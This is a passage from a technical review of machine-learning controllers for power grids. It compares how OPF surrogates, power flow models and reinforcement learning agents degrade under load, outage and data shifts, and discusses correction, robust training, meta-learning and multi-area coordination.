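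On the AC problem, the plain network's error rose from 0.306% to 87.063%. The graph network did worse. All of its cases converged under training conditions, but none converged under heavy load, so it has no error, cost or violation figures there.

The AC results also show that ratios can mislead when reported without the raw values. The plain network's error grew by a factor of about 285. The error of E-NGT, a network trained mainly on cost and physical penalties, grew only by a factor of five, from 15.5% to 77.6%. E-NGT looks far more robust by ratio, but it was already poor before the shift, and both networks were useless after it.

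Five of the methods include physics in their training. One adds a penalty for broken limits to the training loss, another penalises departures from the mathematical conditions for an optimum, and three use related schemes. On the DC problem under heavy load, all five had combined violations between 28.5 and 34.8, higher than the plain network's. The penalties act only during training, on the training loads and the old limits, and nothing checks the network's output afterwards.

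The heavy-load case also changes the operating limits, so it is unclear how much of the collapse comes from the heavier load. Most of the networks receive only the loads as input and had no information about the new limits. Even a network that exactly reproduced the OPF solutions under the old limits would therefore have made errors. Testing the heavier loads under the old limits, wherever a solution exists, would have separated the two causes.

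### QP and FR, the methods that kept within limits

Only two methods kept violations low under heavy load, and both recalculate the dispatch after the network has made its prediction. QP, for DC-OPF, takes the predicted dispatch $\hat P$ and finds the closest dispatch that satisfies every limit:

$$\min_{P}\ \tfrac12\lVert P-\hat P\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to generator limits, line limits and total generation equal to load}$$

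The permitted dispatch closest to a prediction is not necessarily the cheapest. Under heavy load, QP moved a prediction with an error of 66% to the nearest point inside the limits, and the resulting dispatch cost 3.8% more than the optimum. QP's result of zero violations also applies only to the DC model.

Under heavy load, the QP projection took 7.4 milliseconds per case, about 16 times as long as the network alone. A conventional DC solver took 420 milliseconds in the benchmark's reference timing, but much of that is probably due to the reference software, because the projection solves an optimisation over the same limits in far less time. A faster solver might leave little reason to use the network.

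FR, for AC-OPF, checks the neural network's dispatch with a power flow and runs a full AC-OPF if any limit is broken. Under training conditions, all 1,000 test cases on the 118-bus system failed the check, so FR ran the full AC-OPF every time. It took 564 milliseconds, compared with 433 for the reference solver, and 600 milliseconds under heavy load. On the 300-bus system FR was much faster than the reference solver, at 1.6 seconds compared with 14.1, but its recovery step failed in 10.8% of cases and returned the unrepaired result.

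Unlike the networks, both methods also received the new limits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the methods succeeded partly because online optimisation can take in new constraints. This success is therefore weak evidence that the underlying networks generalised.

### Changes in the network

ML-OPF-Bench leaves line outages, the shift that an N-1 rule addresses, to future work. Rivera and colleagues tested power flow surrogates under line outages. They put each model's output into the power flow equations and measured the power left unaccounted for at each bus. This avoids comparing the output with a single stored answer, which would be unfair when a case has several valid solutions.

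CANOS-PF was the most accurate of the three graph networks. After training on 54,000 cases of the 118-bus system with all equipment in service, its average mismatch was 0.027 per unit, or 2.7 MVA on the usual base of 100 MVA. With one line or generator missing, the mismatch was 0.70 per unit, 26 times as high. When half of the training cases had one line or generator missing, the mismatch was 0.059 per unit for single outages and 0.077 for double outages, which the model had never encountered. However, the mismatch on the intact grid rose from 0.027 to 0.038.

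Other shifts remained hard for CANOS-PF. Near the point where voltage collapses and no solution exists, its mismatch was 0.72 even after training on double outages. On a 500-bus grid, the mismatch was about 23. CANOS-PF was also not clearly faster than Newton-Raphson. It took 36 milliseconds per 118-bus case on a graphics processor, while Newton-Raphson on an ordinary processor took 42 milliseconds with everything in service and 12 to 16 with elements out, counting only the cases it solved.

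In *Beyond Accuracy*, Liu, Stiasny and colleagues (2026) changed the grid and its loads together. They built 50 versions of the IEEE 14-bus system by altering its lines step by step, and tested eight neural networks that estimate voltages. They counted a predicted state as feasible if power roughly balanced at every load bus, the implied line flows were close to the true ones, and voltages stayed within a range.

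After training on the original network, the eight models produced "practically feasible" states in 10% to 22% of cases across all 50 networks. When the loads also changed, they did so in at most 6% of cases. On the 20 most altered networks with changed loads, no model produced a practically feasible state.

The practical threshold is very loose, allowing the typical power imbalance at a bus to be twice the typical load there, so a score of zero is a serious failure. The "relaxed" threshold allows eight times the load, so a high score on it means little. The best relaxed score under the combined shift, 42.2%, came from a model that treats each bus separately and ignores the lines.

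The models also performed poorly without any change in conditions. When Liu and colleagues trained and tested them on the same mixture of all 50 networks, no model passed the practical threshold in more than 19.3% of cases. The study therefore shows more clearly that predictions with small voltage errors can imply impossible power flows than how much performance a good surrogate would lose when conditions change. It does not isolate the effect of load either, because the tests with changed loads also used altered networks.

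### Controllers that act for a month

A test of a controller that takes a sequence of actions also has to measure how long the grid keeps running. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on Grid2Op with staff from three transmission operators. Its main metric is the survival rate, the share of a month, divided into five-minute steps, that passes before some demand goes unserved or part of the grid becomes isolated. The table gives results for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, choosing among a limited set of topology actions.

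| Grid and events | PPO alone | PPO, idle while lines are below 95% | PPO, restoring the original topology when lines are below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and sudden outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, sudden outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

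On the smallest grid, a rule to do nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity raised PPO from 0.74 to 0.99 and DQN, another standard algorithm, from 0.07 to 0.86. Much of the harm apparently came from unnecessary actions on a healthy grid. On the larger grids, even the best version lasted less than nine days on average.

Each policy ran on the grid it had trained on, so these figures do not measure performance under shift. The survival rates come from the end of training, which a 48-hour computing limit cut short for some methods. They are closer to the baseline $M(D_0)$ that a shift test would need, but a baseline of 0.04 is too low to show much further loss.

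Survival also doesn't measure how much the controller strains the equipment while keeping the grid running. Marchesini and colleagues trained a version of PPO with an explicit limit on line overloads. It survived poorly on the 14-substation grid and had more severe overloads than the unconstrained version, perhaps because the constrained problem was too hard to learn.

Fujimoto and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) propose evaluating a reinforcement learning agent's performance as a time series, because an average return can hide a decline. They introduce a shift while a trained agent is acting, track its performance afterwards, and estimate how much of the change in performance the shift caused. They argue that causal claims are easier to defend in simulation, because the experimenter controls the environment.

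In a grid simulator, a tester could run the same frozen policy twice from the same state, with the same weather and demand, and introduce the shift in only one of the runs. After many such pairs, the loss at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t=\bar r_t^{\text{ no shift}}-\bar r_t^{\text{ shift}}$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the average reward at that step. Suppose the reward normally falls from 10 to 8 during the evening peak, and that with a line out from six o'clock it falls to 5. Comparing before with after gives a loss of 5, but the outage caused only 3 of it. The curve of $\delta_t$ also distinguishes a controller that recovers within an hour from one that gets steadily worse. On a live grid the run without the shift never happens, so an analyst would have to forecast it from earlier data.

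Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, use a similar paired comparison for controllers that relieve congestion in Grid2Op. They corrupt the measurements the controller receives but leave the grid unchanged. One program imitates faulty meters. At each step, it has a set probability of picking a measurement and, for half an hour on average, either replacing it with zero or multiplying it by a random factor. Two other programs search for the most damaging errors, mostly of no more than 10%.

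They define robustness as how well performance holds up while the data are wrong. They measure the total reward lost, the number of steps before the grid fails, and how often the controller chooses a different action than it would with correct data. A different action may be just as good, so they also score how similar the two actions are by counting shared switch changes and shared substations. They use reward per action to identify controllers that keep the grid running but do a lot of needless switching. They also record how often an error in each input changes the decision, so the operator can see which meters matter most.

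Resilience concerns recovery, and Tjhay and colleagues measure it partly by the area between the reward curves with and without the corrupted data. This area combines the size of the drop in reward with how long it lasts. A controller whose reward falls from 1 to 0 for 10 steps has the same area, 10, as one whose reward falls from 1 to 0.8 for 50 steps, although the first recovers much sooner. An operator would also want to know the largest drop and the time to recovery.

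### Small grids, sampled changes and missing protection

The shift results above come mostly from grids with 14 or 118 buses, while transmission operators manage grids with hundreds or thousands. Even without a shift, the plain network's combined violation score on the AC problem in ML-OPF-Bench rose from 0.006 with 30 buses to 0.076 with 118 and 0.451 with 300. The benchmark's shift tests covered only one system, so it is still unknown whether the degradation ratio also grows with size.

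The changed conditions in these benchmarks are also artificial. ML-OPF-Bench varies loads with Gaussian noise, and PF∆ removes lines and generators at random, whereas a real storm tends to take out neighbouring lines. RL2Grid uses synthetic demand and weather, and its sudden outages are random. Marchesini and colleagues point out that N-1 security requires checking every single-component outage, or using an adversary that picks the outages the controller handles worst.

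In the OPF and power flow benchmarks, a sampling program also selects the operating points used to test the model, so a bad dispatch never affects the next case. These tests therefore cannot detect feedback-induced shift, which doubled the share of dangerous contingencies in Manoharan's experiment. Grid2Op carries each action forward to the next step, but a policy trained in it has already encountered the resulting states during training.

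None of the tests simulates protection in detail. The OPF and power flow benchmarks calculate steady states, and Grid2Op leaves out what happens between its steps. A controller could pass every test described here and still be unprepared for a line fault that makes data centres disconnect, as happened in PJM's territory in July 2026. A steady-state test could at least include the aftermath by removing the line and the load together and scoring the controller's response.

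## Training and adapting controllers for changing conditions

If a controller fails when conditions change, its developers can train it on more varied data, change the training objective, correct its output, or let it keep learning after deployment. The first two approaches require developers to guess in advance how conditions will change, while the last two depend more on an accurate model of the grid at the time the controller is used.

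### Broader data and randomised simulation

Randomised simulation replaces the single training grid with many. Let $\xi$ stand for everything that may vary, such as load, weather, line outages and meter errors, and let $p(\xi)$ be a distribution that the designer chooses. Training then looks for

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

where $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under conditions $\xi$. At the start of each episode, meaning one simulated run from beginning to end, the simulator draws a new $\xi$. The training algorithm then improves the policy on the results of many such runs.

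ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin (2026), in *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience*, randomise wind and solar output this way for a controller that restores power after a storm. Each episode pairs a historical output profile, which the controller cannot see in advance, with a synthetic forecast whose error the designer sets. The forecast is less accurate further ahead, and it updates at every step. A controller trained on exact forecasts would probably learn to trust them too much.

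Training on a wider range of grid conditions has had mixed results. Adding outages to the training cases made Rivera and colleagues' surrogate far more accurate under outages but somewhat less accurate on the intact grid. Afrin and Ardakanian (2026) report in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* that adding stressed cases to the training data in their earlier benchmark, STORM-OPF, did not consistently bring dispatches back within limits.

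A controller may fail because it cannot tell which conditions it is in. Suppose it has to take 10 MW off a line in the two-line corridor. This needs a 20 MW redispatch with both lines in service, but only 10 MW with one line out. A controller that does not receive the topology as an input has to shift 20 MW every time to be safe, however many outages it saw in training. Randomising the topology in training and also supplying it as an input lets the controller shift only 10 MW when a line is out.

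The simulator sets the other limit, because no choice of $p(\xi)$ can produce behaviour that it does not model.

### Training for the worst distribution in a set

Randomised training still averages over $p(\xi)$, so a rare storm keeps its small weight. Distributionally robust training minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution within a set distance of the training distribution $P$:

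$$\min_\pi\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\big[L(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, and $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the set. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives ordinary training.

In the earlier example, storms make up one step in 10,000. A policy with no extra reserve loses 1,000 units in each storm step, and a policy with full reserve loses 0.2 units at every step but nothing extra in storms. A third policy, added here, has partial reserve and loses 0.1 units at every step, plus another 300 in each storm step. If $D$ is total-variation distance and steps are either ordinary or stormy, the worst distribution in the set raises the probability of a storm by $\varepsilon$. The three middle columns give the expected loss per step in that worst case.

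| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Worst-case storm probability | No reserve | Partial reserve | Full reserve | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | No reserve |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | Partial reserve |
| 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Full reserve |

The largest radius costs twice as much as a radius of zero if storms remain at one step in 10,000, but a fifth as much if storms become ten times as frequent. The mathematics does not determine which radius is right. A designer could measure how much past years differ from one another and set the radius $\varepsilon$ accordingly, but a new kind of load may create conditions that none of those years contain.

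The choice of $D$ also determines which distributions the set contains. With the common Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $Q$ can only reweight outcomes that are possible under $P$, so a type of storm missing from the training distribution is excluded however large the radius is. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a set with a radius of 5 MW can include a distribution in which every line flow is 5 MW higher than in training.

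The inner maximisation is easy when the set is defined only by a limit on how much more likely any scenario can be than in training. If the limit is 20 times, the worst expected loss is the average loss over the worst 5% of training scenarios. The builder can run the current policy on 1,000 scenarios, sort them by loss, update the policy on the worst 50 and repeat. Those 50 give a noisier update than all 1,000 would, and a few faulty scenarios, such as ones the grid could not survive under any dispatch, can dominate it. Adversarial training goes further by having an opponent construct the damaging conditions.

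In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System*, Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos (2024) tested a related idea on distribution feeders, the local networks that deliver power to customers. Their controller keeps voltages within range by setting regulators, capacitors and inverters. They use past forecast errors to build an interval around each forecast of load and solar output, designed to contain the true value 95% of the time. They formulate the objective as choosing the controls that give the best result under the worst outcome in those intervals. To avoid solving for that worst outcome, they give the controller the ends of each interval as extra inputs.

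This controller never broke a voltage limit in tests on feeders with 13 buses, 123 buses and 8,500 nodes. The same learning algorithm without the intervals broke limits in 2.3%, 7.6% and 6.3% of voltage checks, respectively. The robust controller lost 8%, 4% and 12% more power in the wires than the version without intervals. A conventional optimiser also avoided every violation, and on the smallest feeder it lost less power than either learned controller.

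The confidence level stayed at 95%, so these results show only one trade-off between caution and cost. The training and test cases also came from the same data set, and the test included forecast errors but not a new climate or a new kind of load. After such a change, intervals built from old forecast errors may no longer contain the true value 95% of the time.

### Correcting the output with a power flow solver

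A builder can check and adjust the network's answer against the current grid instead of preparing the network for every condition. Afrin and Ardakanian argue that learned AC-OPF methods fail under shift partly because they run open loop. The network proposes generator outputs and voltages but gets no feedback on the resulting violations, even if its training included physics.

Their correction has four steps:

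1. Clip the proposed controls $u$ to the range of each generator and run an AC power flow.
2. Check every generator, voltage and line limit. If all hold, accept the dispatch.
3. Otherwise, combine the violations into one score, $\psi(u)=\lVert[r(u)]_+\rVert_2$. The vector $r$ contains the amount by which each quantity exceeds its limit, and $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative entries to zero.
4. Change the controls in the direction that lowers the score fastest and return to the start, for at most 40 power flows.

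The size of the change comes from a rule that aims straight for a score of zero:

$$\Delta u=-\frac{\psi}{\lVert S\nabla\psi\rVert_2^2}\,S^2\nabla\psi$$

The diagonal matrix $S$ puts megawatts and voltages on comparable scales. If a line is 5 MW over its limit and each megawatt of redispatch takes 0.5 MW off it, the rule shifts 10 MW. If the parallel line is out, each megawatt of redispatch takes a full megawatt off the overloaded line, and the rule shifts 5 MW. This works without training the network on the outage, because the gradient comes from the current grid's power flow equations. The Newton-Raphson method already uses most of the necessary derivatives, so computing the gradient doesn't require solving another power flow.

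Afrin and Ardakanian tested three networks on the IEEE 14-bus system. They trained each one with loads within 10% of their usual values, then ran 1,000 cases of each condition below. The table gives the share of uncorrected dispatches that satisfied every limit.

| Condition | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% |
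| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Load moved between regions | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

With the correction, all three networks reached 100% in every row. FSNet did well without it, probably because it already runs its own procedure to reduce violations after each prediction. Corrected dispatches took 64 to 70 milliseconds on average, compared with 220 for a conventional AC-OPF solver. The FR method in ML-OPF-Bench did worse, with no speed advantage on the 118-bus system.

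Corrected DeepOPF dispatches cost between 1% and 10% more, depending on the network, than the cheapest result Afrin and Ardakanian got by running the conventional solver from five starting points. Without those repeated runs, the corrected dispatches looked 4% cheaper than the solver's, because AC-OPF can have several local solutions and the solver often stopped at a poor one.

Afrin and Ardakanian used a very small 14-bus grid and did not test changes in topology. They do not guarantee that the correction's search will find a permitted dispatch within 40 power flows. The conventional solver found one in every test case, so the experiment did not cover emergencies in which no dispatch satisfies every limit. In such an emergency, the correction would use all 40 power flows and return a failure when the operator most needs an answer. It also checks only the grid's present state, so a dispatch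 can pass and still violate N-1 security. It needs correct loads and a correct network model, so a stuck meter would make its checks inaccurate too.

Developers can also put the solver inside the training loop. In *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026) train a network to turn a DC-OPF dispatch into an AC one. During training, an optimisation program moves each dispatch the network proposes to a nearby one that satisfies all AC limits. The distance moved is the training loss, so the network learns to propose dispatches that need little repair. When a line goes out, the DC-OPF runs again without it, and the change reaches the network indirectly through the new DC dispatch.

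On a 9,241-bus system, keeping the optimisation program in use after training produced dispatches within all limits at a cost 0.07% above the reference, but ran only 1.6 times as fast as a conventional solver. Replacing the program with an ordinary power flow raised the speed-up to 40 times, but the cost gap grew to 0.6% and some limits were violated again. The average violation across all quantities was only about 0.0002 per unit, but the largest violation in each case averaged 0.66 per unit, or 66 Mvar of reactive power at a generator.

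Violations hardly changed when Chen, Knueven and Jones removed single lines. However, they left out outages for which the DC-OPF had no solution or the power flow equations were badly conditioned, and these may well be the outages that matter most. They made up 11% of randomly chosen outages and 13% of outages on the most heavily loaded lines.

### Learning a safe starting policy

Correcting a single dispatch doesn't change the policy that produced it. If conditions have changed permanently, the controller needs retraining, and the simplest approach is to retrain it on a schedule. Chen, Knueven and Jones limited training to a week so that an operator could update the network weekly. Weekly updates are too slow for an outage that happened five minutes ago, and learning directly on the live grid is dangerous. Su and colleagues point out that some safe reinforcement learning methods have difficulty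 enforcing limits early in training.

Meta-learning tries to shorten that dangerous early stage by choosing a better starting point. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method, first presented in 2023, that learns a starting policy from a sequence of constrained Markov decision processes. Each process is a task with its own dynamics, rewards and limits. For a grid, one task might be one outage. The method works as follows:

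1. Begin the task with the current starting policy and train for $M$ steps with an algorithm called CRPO. It improves the reward while the constraints hold, and works on reducing a violation when one does not.
2. Use the recorded runs to estimate how often the resulting policy visits each state.
3. Move the starting policy towards the resulting policy, giving more weight to states it visits often, and adjust the learning rate.
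4. Begin the next task from the new starting policy.

After $T$ tasks, Khattar and colleagues judge the method by two averages:

$$\bar R_0=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(J_{t,0}(\pi_t^*)-\mathbb{E}\big[J_{t,0}(\hat\pi_t)\big]\Big),\qquad \bar R_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[J_{t,i}(\hat\pi_t)\big]-d_{t,i}\Big)$$

Here $\hat\pi_t$ is the policy learned on task $t$, and $\pi_t^*$ is the best policy that satisfies the constraints. $J_{t,0}$ is the expected reward, $J_{t,i}$ is the expected cost for constraint $i$, and $d_{t,i}$ is the limit on that cost. The average optimality gap $\bar R_0$ is the average reward lost, and $\bar R_i$ is the average constraint violation.

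The starting policy matters because of the bound for a single task. With exact value estimates, both the gap and the violation are at most

$$\frac{2D_t}{\alpha M}+\alpha B$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $D_t$ is the KL divergence between the best policy and the starting policy, averaged over the states the best policy visits, and $B$ is a constant for the task. The learning rate $\alpha=\sqrt{2D_t/(BM)}$ makes this smallest, at $2\sqrt{2D_tB/M}$. Cutting $D_t$ to a quarter therefore halves the bound, or gives the same bound with a quarter of the training steps.

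Over many tasks, $\bar R_0$ and every $\bar R_i$ are at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{T^{-1/2}+E/T+\hat D^{2}}{M}\right)^{1/2}$$

where $E$ is the accumulated error from using estimates, and $\hat D^2$ is the average divergence between the learned policies and the best single starting policy. More tasks shrink the term $T^{-1/2}$ but leave $\hat D^2$ alone. Experience of a hundred outages helps little if every outage needs a very different response.

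The definition of $\bar R_i$ has a serious weakness for a grid because tasks below the limit offset tasks above it. If nine outages each end 1 unit below the limit and the tenth ends 9 units above, the average violation is zero. The measure also covers only the final trained policy, so it excludes violations by policies tried during training. Khattar and colleagues leave zero violation to future work.

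The main experiments use Frozen Lake, a small grid-shaped maze with holes, and Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum. When the tasks were dissimilar, the method reached higher rewards and lower violations sooner than most of the alternatives. On Acrobot, a policy pre-trained on another task also earned high rewards but failed to satisfy both constraints, so a policy's good score on one task does not show that it will start safely on the next. Both problems are much smaller than a power grid. The constant $B$ grows with the number of states times the number of actions, and 30 lines that can each be in or out of service have more than a billion combinations.

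### Restoring power to critical loads

Jin's slides, *Robustness → Antifragility*, list critical load restoration as an application of meta-safe reinforcement learning, with the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory as partner. The 2026 version by ul Abdeen and colleagues adapts quickly but drops the part of the method that deals with constraints.

In this problem, a storm or other extreme event has cut a distribution feeder off from the main grid. Local solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and fuel generators have to supply hospitals and other important loads. At each step the controller sets how much of each load to serve and how much power each battery and generator provides. The reward rises with the load served, weighted by priority. It falls when the controller drops a load it had restored or when a voltage leaves its range. Because voltage violations only reduce the reward, the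 controller can still violate a limit when doing so lets it serve enough extra load to raise the total reward.

On each training task, the algorithm tries many random variations of the policy's parameters and moves towards the ones that earn more. After task $m$, it updates the starting parameters:

$$\phi_{m+1}=\phi_m+\frac1m\big(\hat\phi_m-\phi_m\big)$$

where $\hat\phi_m$ are the parameters learned on that task. With the step size $1/m$, the starting point is simply the average of everything learned so far. That is cheap to compute, but it closely resembles a baseline that did poorly in Khattar and colleagues' experiments, where they credited their own method's advantage partly to weighting states by how often a policy visits them.

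In the reported tests on 13-bus and 123-bus feeders, the controller adapted to a new scenario in 2 to 4 episodes, compared with 15 to 20 for standard reinforcement learning. It reduced average interruption time by 27% to 41% relative to all the alternatives, and it was the only method to restore 90% of the load within the time allowed. One alternative, a conventional controller that solves a new optimisation at each step, used a linear power flow model, whereas the learned controller trained on the full nonlinear one. Part of the difference between them may therefore come from the power flow model.

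Each episode in these experiments is a complete restoration that begins with every load switched off. A real outage allows only one restoration, so the 2 to 4 practice episodes would have to run in a simulator that already matches the damaged feeder, yet ul Abdeen and colleagues criticise optimisation methods for needing an accurate model in an emergency. They also assume that switching is finished, the feeder is energised again, and demand stays constant, which removes some of the hardest parts of a real restoration.

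### Conditions that keep changing

Meta-learning treats each outage as a separate task, but demand and equipment also change gradually, with no clear point at which one task ends. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, bound the loss when rewards, constraints and dynamics all drift. They use dynamic regret, the total reward lost over $N$ episodes compared with the best policy for each episode. Leaving out constants and factors for the size of the problem, the bound grows as

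$$N^{3/4}\,B_{\text{change}}^{1/3}$$

where $B_{\text{change}}$ is the total amount of change over the whole period. If that total is fixed, the average loss per episode falls as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. If the grid keeps changing at a steady rate, $B_{\text{change}}$ grows in proportion to $N$ and the bound grows as $N^{13/12}$. That is faster than the number of episodes, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. One version of the result also weakens when some episodes leave little room to satisfy the constraints, and a congested grid has little room.

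Later work removes some of these limits. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) offers a method that does not require knowing $B_{\text{change}}$ in advance, and claims zero constraint violation. But according to *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024), both bounds allow safe episodes to cancel out violations. The 2024 paper's own analysis counts only the violations. Later safe operation does not repair a power line that has burned out, so a builder should check whether a guarantee lets safe episodes offset violations.

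### Can a grid controller gain from shocks?

*Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) calls for controllers that do more than keep up with changing conditions. It argues that robust systems resist known disturbances but still fail in rare events that nobody planned for. An antifragile system would use frequent small shocks to prepare for a large one, much as a vaccine prepares the immune system.

Jin's formal definition also uses dynamic regret. Let $V$ measure how much the environment changes during a run. A system is antifragile if its regret equals $h(V)$ for some strictly concave function $h$, even when the best decision keeps changing at fixed intervals. If $h(V)=\sqrt V$, for example, raising $V$ from 100 to 400 only doubles the regret, from 10 to 20.

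This definition requires less than gaining from shocks. A strictly concave function that never becomes negative has to keep rising as $V$ grows, so the controller's total regret, its shortfall against the ideal decisions, still grows with more change. The controller learns from disturbances only in the sense that its regret per unit of change falls, from 0.1 to 0.05 in the example.

Even this may be impossible in general. Jin reviews mathematical results for conditions that an opponent changes unpredictably, including one where regret over $T$ steps grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T(1+V)}$. If conditions change every $K$ steps, $V$ is about $T/K$ and the regret is at least proportional to $T/\sqrt K$, so the controller never catches up. Jin replies that real environments have more structure than an opponent would provide, such as physical laws, recurring hidden states and changes that can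 be forecast. Seasons and many storms have this kind of structure. He also warns that assuming too much predictability can rule out the surprises the system is supposed to survive, and the sudden loss of data-centre load in July 2026 was one such surprise.

A more practical objection is that nobody can let a controller cause blackouts to learn from them. Jin accepts much of this, citing strict regulation, the difficulty of finding a safe level of stress, and the risk that a disturbance in one part of a connected system spreads to others. He proposes using simulations, past failures and natural disruptions instead, and starting with low-risk parts of the system. His slides add near failures and imagined failures as sources of feedback.

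The reply is convincing within its limits because near misses and simulations can make up for each other's weaknesses. A real near miss happens only once, but engineers can use it to correct a simulator, which contains only what its builders put in, and then repeat the failure thousands of times. After the July event, they could add voltage-sensitive load to a simulator, adjust the simulator until it reproduces the recorded voltages, and then vary the fault, the season and the amount of load. A controller could train on those variations offline and return to service only after new tests.

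Each step depends on good recordings, which are still scarce for large loads. Near misses are also a biased sample, since they include only events the grid survived under its current operators and protection. They show little about what would have happened if a learned controller had acted differently. Jin's paper is a theoretical proposal and reports no grid experiment, so it remains to be shown that a controller trained on near misses handles new kinds of failure better.

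## Designing controllers that decide together

A controller that returns to service after retraining has to share the grid with other controllers. Neighbouring areas have their own control rooms, and a redispatch in one area changes the flows on its neighbours' lines. Transmission and distribution operators can also interfere with each other. If a transmission operator calls for 5 MW from the home batteries on a feeder to support frequency, and one of the feeder's lines can carry only 3 MW, meeting the request would help the wider grid but overload that line.

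Devices also need to be designed to work together, because inverters that would each pass a test alone can make the voltage unstable as a group. Suppose an inverter adjusts its reactive power in steps, each of which removes 80% of the voltage deviation it measures. A voltage that is 1% too high falls to 0.2% too high after one step and 0.04% after two. If three of these inverters are close together and act at the same moment, their combined correction is 240% of the deviation, so the voltage goes from 1% too high to 1.4% too low, then to almost 2% too high.

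In *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, Jin (2025) considers multi-agent reinforcement learning essential as grids grow larger and more complex. In this approach, several controllers learn in the same environment. Jin also lists system-wide safety across many distributed resources as an unsolved problem.

### Two areas and one price

Suppose area A produces power at a marginal cost of $20+0.1P$ dollars per megawatt-hour and area B at $30+0.1P$, where $P$ is the area's own output in megawatts. Each area has a demand of 200 MW. If each covers its own demand, A spends 6,000 dollars an hour and B spends 8,000, for a total of 14,000.

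A's last megawatt costs 40 dollars and B's costs 50, so moving a little production from B to A saves money. Further shifts save money until both marginal costs reach 45 dollars, with A producing 250 MW and B producing 150 MW. The total cost is then 13,750 dollars an hour, and the line between the areas carries 50 MW.

A central controller that knew both cost curves could calculate this directly. A coordinator who doesn't know them can find the same answer by announcing a price $\lambda$. Each area offers the output at which its marginal cost equals the price, so $P_A=10(\lambda-20)$ and $P_B=10(\lambda-30)$. The coordinator then adjusts the price in proportion to the shortage:

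$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda+\eta\,(400-P_A-P_B)$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.025 and a starting price of 40, the negotiation goes as follows.

| Round | Price | Offer from A | Offer from B | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.00 | 200 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 2 | 42.50 | 225 MW | 125 MW | 50 MW |
| 3 | 43.75 | 237.5 MW | 137.5 MW | 25 MW |
| 4 | 44.38 | 243.8 MW | 143.8 MW | 12.5 MW |
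| Limit | 45.00 | 250 MW | 150 MW | 0 MW |

The shortage halves in every round and is below 1 MW by the eighth. Each extra dollar brings a combined 20 MW from the two areas, so one round with step size $\eta$ multiplies the shortage by $1-20\eta$. At $\eta=0.1$ the price alternates between 40 and 50 forever, and at any larger value the swings grow.

### Wrong forecasts and lost messages

The negotiation balances supply against the demand that the areas report. Suppose B forecasts 160 MW when its customers will really use 200 MW. The coordinator now looks for 360 MW and finds it at a price of 43, with 230 MW from A and 130 MW from B. The grid is 40 MW short even though all the messages arrived, the price converged, and both areas chose their cheapest response.

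Frequency falls until reserves make up the difference. If the reserves are in A, the flow from A to B rises to 70 MW instead of the planned 30. The error in B's forecast would then overload a connecting line with a limit of 60 MW. More rounds of negotiation would not help, since they would all use the same wrong forecast. The coordinator needs a measurement from the grid, such as its frequency.

The harm from a lost message depends on its direction. If the price stops reaching A after the first round, A stays at 200 MW. The coordinator raises the price to 50, B produces 200 MW, and supply meets demand at the old cost of 14,000 dollars. If A instead receives every price but its replies are lost, a coordinator that keeps using A's last reported offer of 200 MW will also raise the price to 50. A then produces 300 MW and B 200 MW, which is 100 MW more than demand.

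A safer rule would cancel the negotiation when a reply is missing and have each area cover its own demand. In this example, the fallback costs 250 dollars an hour. It also requires each area to keep enough generation of its own, but an area may close some of its plants after a long period of successful trading.

### Four designs compared

| Design | Information needed to act | Guarantee | When messages are lost |
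|---|---|---|---|
| One central controller | Measurements, limits and costs from the whole grid | Can enforce every limit in its model, if a solution exists | No new instructions arrive; a failed centre affects every area |
| Prices or distributed optimisation | Local costs and limits, plus several rounds of messages | Reaches the cheapest solution if the problem is convex and the method's conditions hold | Can stall, or settle on an unbalanced result |
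| Joint training, separate execution | Local measurements, sometimes with a few from neighbours; the whole grid during training | Usually only test results | Controllers can keep acting, but any that use neighbours' data receive unfamiliar inputs |
| Local rules with proven stability | Local voltage, sometimes with neighbours' voltages | Voltages settle, under the assumptions of the proof | Purely local rules are unaffected; for others, the disturbance grows with the error |

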